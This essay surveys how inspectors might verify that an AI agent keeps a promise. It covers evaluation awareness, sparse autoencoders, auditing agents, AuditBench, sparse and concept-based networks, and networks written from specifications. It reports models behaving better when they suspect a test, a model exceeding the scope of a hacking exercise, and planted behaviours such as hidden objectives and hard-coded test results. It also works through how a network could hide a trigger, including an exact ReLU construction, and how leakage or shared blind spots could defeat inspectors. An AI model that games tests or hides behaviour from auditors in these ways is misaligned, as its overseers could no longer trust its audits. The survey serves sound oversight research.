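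A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic examined this in Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of that model's system card, activations showed awareness of being tested in about 29 per cent of audit scenarios. Anthropic used contrasting prompts to build steering vectors for this awareness and related concepts, then suppressed those concepts with the vectors. The model became more willing to help with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

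This is causal evidence that some of the model's good conduct depended on whatever the vectors changed. But suppressing the idea that someone is watching might also weaken caution in general, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would behave if it believed nobody was watching.

Anthropic also trained an SAE on one layer of Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. *Overview* reports that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively. If ordinary messages can produce the same effect, a partner's tone could influence whether an agent keeps a pact.

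Awareness of tests was more common in Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An AI judge scored audit transcripts from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's suspicion of a test to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

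An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, behaved on a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a quick, tentative experiment on one task, but a partner who saw Fable 5.2 do the task only with that line in the prompt would have underestimated its cheating rate about fivefold.

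An inspector could set aside the transcripts in which suspicion affected a choice. If there are no breaches in 1,000 transcripts, the breach rate is below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and cutting the sample to 570 raises that limit only to about 0.5 per cent. But the remaining 570 might mostly be scenarios in which the model has little to gain from a breach, which would make them poor evidence about real temptations.

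### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model gets from one prompt to its next word. To draw one, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features trained to imitate them. They run the prompt and add correction terms so the output exactly matches the original model's. Then they calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and delete the weakest connections.

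In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" then lead to "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

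They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper from Anthropic, reported that without the correction terms the imitation chose the same next word as the original model about half the time. Anthropic gave no figure for how much of the computation a graph explains, saying only that it was a fraction, even for short and simple prompts. A person needed a few hours to understand a graph. The graphs also don't explain why each attention head attends to particular words, and a decision rule could depend partly on that.

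If the same success rate held at the reservoir, an inspector who drew graphs for 1,000 histories would get useful but incomplete explanations for about 250 of them. The other 750 would probably include many of the complicated histories, where the partner most needs an explanation.

### Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the features covered at most about 3 per cent of the concepts in Sonnet. They could still be useful if they covered the relevant ones.

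In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that combined about twenty features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept them as one tool among several.

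*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar result. Averaged over many datasets, probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes, even when labelled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, conditions that might have favoured SAEs. Some future kind of SAE might do better, according to the post.

Both comparisons favour probes because the researchers had labelled examples, which don't exist for an unknown trigger. But SAEs may not find the trigger either, since they missed many rare features in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

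### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

In 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, and he compared it to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei argued that outward behaviour can't settle whether a model is deceptive, because a deceptive model would hide its deception. He thought recent progress on features and circuits had put the field on the right track, but he worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to catch up. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still counted interpretability among the main defences, because it could in principle predict what a model would do in situations that nobody can test.

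Even if Anthropic meets its goal, a scan that reliably detects most problems could miss the one that matters to a particular partner. The scan would still be useful, but it would not guarantee how a model behaves in the worst case.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools have too many errors and blind spots to provide high confidence that a system is safe. Finding evidence of deception is much easier than ruling it out, because any part of the network that nobody has explained could contain deception. Nanda considers behavioural tests unreliable too, so he recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence.

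The value of an extra layer of checking depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10 per cent of bad models and interpretability tools miss 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, both miss only 3 per cent. If the interpretability tools miss every bad model that the tests miss, the combined miss rate is still 10 per cent. A committer that prepares its network to evade both would push the combined rate towards 10 per cent.

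In December 2025, Nanda's team turned this position into a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team planned to start from problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks that stand in for them, and try simple methods before complicated ones. One of the paper's examples was Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used vectors from contrasting prompts and did not require a full understanding of the network.

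In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the aim of full mechanistic understanding. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour emerges from vast numbers of interactions, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out most of what the model has learned. They also think years of effort have produced little of practical use. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activation across the whole network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and learning to monitor and control those patterns.

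This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to understand an entire language model. But a partner is asking only whether the network can take one forbidden action in a stated set of situations. The top-down approach doesn't answer that question either. When researchers edit a pattern that tracks honesty, the model's answers change, so the pattern influences behaviour, but it may not be the only thing that controls it.

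Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious approach as a long-term bet. He wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he expects deeper understanding to remain valid as models change. This approach may take a long time to succeed, since ARC has still not succeeded with an AlgZoo network that has only 432 parameters. The pragmatic approach is better for a developer that has to release a model next month, but it is much less likely to produce a promise that a partner could rely on in an untested situation.

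### What the published audits support

Inspectors could conclude from an audit that a model has a problem, that they found no problem, or that no problem exists. One well-confirmed case is enough to show that a model has a problem, and the published audits contain several, including the invented game results.

The value of a "no problem found" result depends on how often the search misses problems, and nobody knows how often searches miss unknown problems in released models.

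None of the published audits supports the third conclusion, and the case of Claude Mythos 5 is a reason not to infer it from the second. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. The UK government's AI Security Institute then gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

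Nine in 43 is about 21 per cent, so twenty runs of the same exercise would have had about a 99 per cent chance of exposing the behaviour at least once. An assessment can miss even common behaviour if it doesn't include the situations that produce it. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added scenarios to test for attempts to escape containment. It also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

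Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive to be "very unlikely", but did not claim to have shown that no problem exists. The alignment assessment was only one of four grounds for this judgment. The report claimed that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts was low, but acknowledged that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A trigger in a committer's network would be a case of this context-specific misalignment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment remained low, but described changes in such risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes".

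Anthropic tested one way a model might evade an audit, by misbehaving so rarely that testers would probably never see it. It asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1 per cent of the time. When the prompt supplied neither a source of randomness nor a procedure for producing one, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts, although following the instruction would have meant taking it about 40 times. This is reassuring about models that would have to choose at random when to misbehave, but a model with a trigger doesn't need that ability, because the situation determines when it misbehaves. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations, probably too few to include a trigger that comes up once in ten million decisions. Decoding the model's activations during those investigations would therefore probably not reveal such a trigger either.

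## AI systems as inspectors

A person who spent five minutes labelling each of the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would need 2.5 million hours, or about 1,250 working years, and would end up with only a list of names. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* makes the same point about vision models with millions of neurons. Explanations of the kind ARC seeks may also be too large for anyone to read. Inspecting a whole network therefore requires machines to do most of the work.

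### From hypothesis to experiment

The simplest automated method labels one feature at a time. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description. A second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random dictionaries that did almost as well on this kind of score as fully trained ones.

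An automated interpretability agent also designs and runs its own experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one called MAIA, built from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. To find out what a neuron in a vision model detects, MAIA writes short programs that call a set of tools. It often starts with the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most. If they show bow ties, it can generate pictures of a bow tie on a child and on a pet to check whether the neuron detects the tie or its wearer. It then revises its description and tests again. To limit confirmation bias, it can show the pictures to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments.

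The researchers tested MAIA on real neurons from three vision models and on artificial neurons with known rules, such as one that detects a dog only if there is also a leash. In many cases, its descriptions predicted the neurons' activity as well as human experts' descriptions did. But people had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from small samples. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts. The agent is instructed to run one to three tests at a time and update its hypothesis after each batch, and it has to conclude after 25 rounds.

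*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the paper's case studies. The first proposes a hypothesis, drawing on a database of 13,000 studies. The second turns it into an experiment, using a library of 32 methods. The third checks the data and tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model. If it doesn't, the fourth sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision, until the conclusion holds up or the budget runs out.

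In one case study, Mechanist investigated how models separate facts from other people's beliefs. After reading that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may give Los Angeles as the real location, although the right answer is New Jersey. Mechanist hypothesised that two computations were interfering with each other. It ranked the attention heads of Pythia 1B by importance and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about what James believes from 86 to 34 per cent, and switching off three others cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 78 to 21 per cent. Switching off random heads had little effect.

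To measure reliability, the researchers had Mechanist test claims from 16 papers without giving it the papers themselves. Human experts gave it average scores of 83 to 92 per cent for its use of data, design, execution and analysis, but only 67 per cent on the safety papers. The scores mostly reflect how well Mechanist did the research, so a high score doesn't prove that it found the true mechanism. Mechanist can run unattended, but Wang and colleagues recommend that people set the goals and criteria for success.

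### Agents that search for planted behaviours

Inspecting a model is harder than explaining a given behaviour, because the inspector hasn't been told which behaviour to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents built at Anthropic to do this job. Their investigator agent played the auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had designed for human teams. It had to inspect a language model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so.

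The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in only 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and access to the training data, which a committer's partner may lack, were key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so its results may be better here than they would be elsewhere.

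A second agent wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88 per cent of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to review the transcripts.

The success rates of the investigator and of the agent that held conversations don't show how often they would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which a dishonest committer would do.

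### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools that an auditing agent might use. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They made four models with each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method on one model in each pair.

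The inspector was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
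| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best setups, a second model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques worked no better than chat alone.

Tools that use the model's activations helped only with the easiest targets. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, including SAEs, steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Well-chosen questions were therefore more useful than access to activations. This limits what a partner can expect to gain from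 seeing the weights, since a dishonest committer would submit the kind of model that is hardest to audit.

One model had been trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and to behave normally with everyone else, so the user's affiliation worked much like a trigger. No activation tool helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent tested this lead and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version. The method worked because the model had learned what the trigger looked like while being trained on the behaviour. It might not find a trigger that a committer wrote directly into the weights without such training.

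The agents also failed to make full use of the tools and evidence they had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the basic text-continuation tool, they never used it. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Inspectors more capable than Haiku 4.5 may make better use of such evidence.

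Other studies disagree about how much activations help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents did better on an auditing benchmark when they could read activations decoded into text, and could succeed even without the training data. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the decoded text, but found that training the decoder for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

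All these tests used behaviours that researchers had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that arose naturally. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. An AI predictor then had to judge whether each of many such edits would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, decoded text and SAE features) made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone.

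The tools' outputs usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Steering and patching might have done better, but the researchers excluded them because a predictor that can intervene could come close to running the experiment itself. This test is the closest to what the partner needs, because the partner also wants to know how a changed detail would affect behaviour, such as whether an agent would still keep the pact if the history mentioned a drought.

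### The regress of trust

If the partner relies on an AI inspector, it must also trust that second network, which may produce misleading explanations. A good score on AuditBench doesn't rule this out, because the score is a record of past behavior, and a similar record was not enough to show which rule the committer's network follows. The partner could have a third network inspect the second, but would then have to trust the third.

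In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small set of extra weights that, when added to a model, make it describe its own planted behaviours. With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best activation tool. But the evidence comes from the network under suspicion. When they tried the adapter on a copy of the model from the auditing game, the model reported 16 of 52 planted habits but never the objective behind them.

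A reader of the 2025 results suggested having models with planted behaviours audit copies of themselves, to see whether they report a fault they share. This would be a useful test of an inspector, but the chain of inspectors still has to end in something the partner trusts for another reason.

### Answers that a simple program can check

The partner doesn't have to trust an inspector whose claims it can check. If the inspector reports a history in which the committer breaks the pact, the partner can run the network on that history to confirm it. The labels in the study by Karvonen and colleagues don't require trust in the inspector either, because they come from rerunning the model on the edited prompt and are valid whichever AI proposed the edit. A complete investigation in that study costs only one or two dollars.

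A claim that no breach exists is much harder to check. A formal proof would be enough, since a small program can verify each step no matter who wrote the proof, but researchers have such proofs only for very small networks or narrow ranges of input. Without one, the partner can check a random sample of the inspector's predictions. If 5 per cent of them are false, 59 checks have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. But if the inspector makes a million predictions and only the one about the trigger is false, 59 checks have about a 0.006 per cent chance of catching it. If the inspector leaves the trigger out of its predictions, this method cannot detect the omission, because none of the predictions is false.

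A check can also be simple but measure the wrong thing. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that people mainly judge explanations decoded from activations by how well a second model can reconstruct the activations from them, which doesn't ensure that the explanations are true.

### Inspectors of different origin

The partner could instead use several inspectors and reject the network if any of them flags it. Suppose there are three, and each misses 20 per cent of bad networks. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of bad networks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same networks, they still miss 20 per cent, so the second and third inspectors don't help.

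A case in between is more realistic. Suppose 10 per cent of bad networks have a fault that no inspector can see, and each inspector independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each inspector still misses 20 per cent overall, but all three miss the same 10.1 per cent, and adding inspectors cannot bring this below 10 per cent. The last column of the table shows the largest loss a partner could risk for a possible gain of 1, if half of all committers are dishonest and the inspectors approve every sound network.

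| How the inspectors fail | Bad networks that all three miss | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 125 |
| Half of each one's misses are common to all | 10.1% | about 10 |
| Always together | 20% | 5 |

AuditBench shows that failures can cluster strongly on particular models. On one version of a model that argues against regulating AI, the chat-only agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. If it had a 35.5 per cent chance of success in every run, it would almost never succeed fewer than twice in 16. On the same version, the agent succeeded 8 times with SAE features and 15 times with each of two kinds of automatically written prompts. Repeating the same inspection is therefore much less useful than changing the method.

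Using inspectors from different developers may help too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five AI models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, look for errors in a benchmark. Together they exactly identified 83.3 per cent of the known errors. But inspectors from different developers can rely on the same tools. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and the activation tools didn't help those models either. Barez and colleagues recommend generating explanations with different models and reviewing any that disagree, which would catch errors that only one model makes but miss errors they all make.

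The partner could measure the overlap by giving all three inspectors the same planted networks. But even if no model in AuditBench got past all three, its 56 models would be too few to show that the inspectors rarely fail together. The upper 95 per cent confidence limit on their joint miss rate would be 5.2 per cent, and lowering it to 0.8 per cent would take about 370 networks.

### An inspector simple enough to understand

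The regress would also end with an inspector that people fully understood. A weak model wouldn't necessarily qualify, since nobody can explain all the computations of Haiku 4.5, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, or even those of some far smaller networks. For now, a fully understood inspector has to be something like a short program or a linear probe. A linear probe on GPT-2 small has 768 weights and a constant, and anyone can see how it combines its inputs, but that doesn't show what the inputs mean. Nothing this simple could search a large network for an unknown trigger.

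It could, however, check the work of a stronger inspector. At the reservoir, a powerful AI that the partner doesn't trust could propose the histories most likely to cause a breach. A short program would run the committer's network on each one and compare the withdrawal with the quota. The partner could then be sure of any breach the program found, whatever the AI's motives. If the program found none, the partner would still depend on how thoroughly the AI had searched. To test this, the partner could secretly mix networks with known triggers into those it sends for inspection, and reward the AI only for breaches that the program confirms. The share of known triggers that the AI missed would estimate its miss rate, at least for triggers like the planted ones.

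## Networks built or trained to be easier to inspect

Apart from a few test networks, the networks that inspectors have examined were not designed to be easy to inspect. A committer could build a network that is. Commercial developers have little reason to accept a slower or weaker model because it is easier to inspect, but a committer has more reason to, since its promise is worth more if the partner can check it.

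### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because nearly every neuron is connected to nearly every number in the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained without most of these connections. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the share to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

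The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other activation was held at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

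The researchers also used their understanding of a circuit to predict mistakes. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Longer text lowers the average, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A partner needs predictions like this, about inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

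The search can also find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, got smaller circuits from sparse models too. Drori then searched for a circuit that did a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found one with about 30 neurons and channels that was over 95 per cent accurate. In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. The search used only sentences that named one man and one woman. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. Drori blames the search method, not the sparse training.

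An inspector could skip the search and read every weight. At five minutes each, 50,000 nonzero weights would take one person about two working years, compared with 1,250 years for the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the reading. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, which they then tested on new text. They found reliable short rules for 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, but only 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models.

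A sparse network still has plenty of room for a trigger. If gauge readings are whole numbers, three neurons can detect one exact reading c:

ReLU(x − c + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − 1)

This equals 1 when x = c and 0 otherwise. Nine such neurons can detect three exact readings, and a tenth can check that all three occur together. The tenth neuron stays at zero on ordinary histories, so removing all ten together would change nothing, and the search for small circuits would leave the trigger out. The one-weight-at-a-time method might reveal a clue, because setting one gauge's −2 weight to zero could activate the tenth neuron on ordinary readings well above c. An inspector who read the weights directly would also have a fair chance of noticing the trigger, because each neuron has so few incoming connections.

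Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They have not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Circuits for anything like a decision to keep a promise would also be much larger. In a comment on Leo Gao's post about the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than a couple of neurons and attention channels.

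To avoid having to make the whole network sparse, Gao and colleagues tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and MLP. When they edited the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the edit into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other kind. A second edit, on a different task, had a weaker effect. They suggest building sparse models of narrow but important behaviours such as deception. But the sparse model would only give a partner an explanation of the committer's network, and like any other explanation, it could leave out a trigger.

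Limiting how many neurons are active hurts a model's performance much less than limiting how many connections exist. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activated it with 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 meant making the layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. But each neuron still connects to the whole residual stream, so its weights are harder to read than in a network with few connections.

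### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from that list alone. At the reservoir, the list might include "partner overdrew" and "water is low". If the final step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model's score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps the model recognise men. Leakage doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, so it is hard to notice. A committer's network could score "partner overdrew" at 0.02 in a wet year and 0.04 in a drought, and that difference could change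 the output of the final step.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove that signal, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that weaker leakage can still happen with yes-or-no concepts. Ten such concepts, all unrelated to the decision, could together carry ten bits of hidden information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model with concept labels taken from the wrong examples. These labels carry no information about the right answer, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own design passed, while an older one leaked strongly. Such tests can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on two standard measures of leakage, and the one with by far the lowest scores predicted its answers from the image instead of from its concepts. A dishonest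 committer could do the same, presenting concepts that show no leakage but play no part in the decision.

The largest model of this kind is probably Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters, and its builders labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its activation h into three parts:

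h = k + u + ε

k is a sum of named concepts, u is a sum of concepts the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The three parts' contributions to each word add up exactly, and anyone can edit a named concept to strengthen or weaken it.

The concept layer takes up about 4 per cent of the parameters, and the model scores within roughly 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computation. The design sacrifices little performance partly because it blocks no information. Since ε is defined as everything the concepts miss, the three parts always add up to the original activation. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped ε during training to discourage the model from relying on it, and concepts ended up with 87.6 per cent of the influence on the output. That figure includes the model's own unnamed concepts, which far outnumber the named ones.

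A partner could require the decision to depend on k alone, which would probably make the model less capable. Even then, an ordinary transformer would determine when each concept is active. If falling water levels activated "partner overdrew", the agent would still break the pact in a drought, even though the final step was fully readable.

### Networks written from a specification

In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model read a plain-language description of a task and wrote a program that set every weight of a small network without training. The researchers then tried to prove that each network was correct on every input in a stated domain. They succeeded for 12 of 15, though one first needed a correction. Each proof took about a minute or less on an ordinary processor.

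One of the 12 networks checks the last digit of 16-digit card numbers and has 31,298 weights. Trying all 10¹⁶ numbers would take far too long, but the network's hidden values depend only on running totals. By working through the digits one at a time, the researchers found that only 145 combinations could occur, so checking those covers every card number. The weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so the computer makes no rounding errors and the proof applies to the network as it actually runs.

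The proofs also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths is correct only up to a distance of 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted that, on a chain where each step has length 5, it would first go wrong at step 820, and it did. With less precise 16-bit arithmetic, it went wrong at the first step, so a partner would also have to confirm which number format the committer's hardware uses.

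The researchers also altered single weights to see whether ordinary testing would catch the resulting errors. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 7.4 per cent of the alterations that made a network incorrect, while the proofs caught all of them. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt was provably exact for 25 of 30 new specifications. The other five, all tax schedules, were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income tested.

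An agent also has to act well over a series of steps. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write small networks to control a simulated taxi, then used a program to compute the exact probability that each network would meet a requirement. The taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose a best action in only 37.9 per cent of possible situations but met the requirement with probability 1. After a revision, it chose a best action in 98.4 per cent of situations, but the probability fell to 0. Choosing between the two versions by these percentages would therefore have selected the one that failed the requirement. Another revision, guided by the checking program, restored the probability to 1.

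These networks are tiny, and the taxi's world had fewer than 17,000 situations. The method also requires an exact specification of what the network should do, which nobody can write for open-ended negotiation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a network can be proved to meet its specification even when the specification is wrong. If a specification compared each withdrawal, rather than the day's total, with the daily quota, a certified network would let an agent drain the reservoir in a hundred small withdrawals.

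### Models that report on themselves

A committer that needs a large trained network could train it to describe its own decision rule. Barez and colleagues call this "introspective interpretability" and list it as one of six main directions in the field. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) instead trains a separate assistant to interpret the model.

The training could work without anyone knowing the true rule. After the network decides to keep the pact, the trainer asks whether it would have kept it if the water had been two metres lower. The trainer then changes the water level in the history, runs the network again and rewards the answer if it matches the result. Over many questions, the network should become better at predicting its own decisions, and the partner could check a sample of its answers the same way.

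But a network may compute its reports differently from its actions, so a true report about one situation doesn't ensure a true report about another. Even a million random training questions would probably not include the one-in-ten-million trigger, so the network could deny having a trigger without losing any reward. Shenoy and colleagues' adapters made a model admit to some of its planted habits but never to the objective behind them, which suggests that this problem also arises in practice. Self-reports are most useful as leads, because an inspector can confirm an admission by running the network but can't confirm a denial.

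### A small module for the binding decision

A committer might only need to make part of its network readable. A large network could negotiate, forecast and plan, while a small certified module made the final decision on withdrawals.

For the reservoir, such a module needs only two neurons. Let r be the number of whole litres by which a withdrawal would take the day's total over the quota, let o be 1 if the partner has overdrawn and 0 if not, and let B be the largest possible value of r. The module computes

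v = ReLU(r − Bo) − ReLU(r − Bo − 1)

and blocks the withdrawal when v = 1. If the partner has kept its quota, v is 1 for any positive r. If the partner has overdrawn, v is always 0. If r can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, there are 40,002 possible inputs, and the partner can check them all in a moment. A short program would do the same job, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that for a stand-alone rule the program is simpler. A written network is useful when the rule has to run inside a larger network or on hardware that runs only networks.

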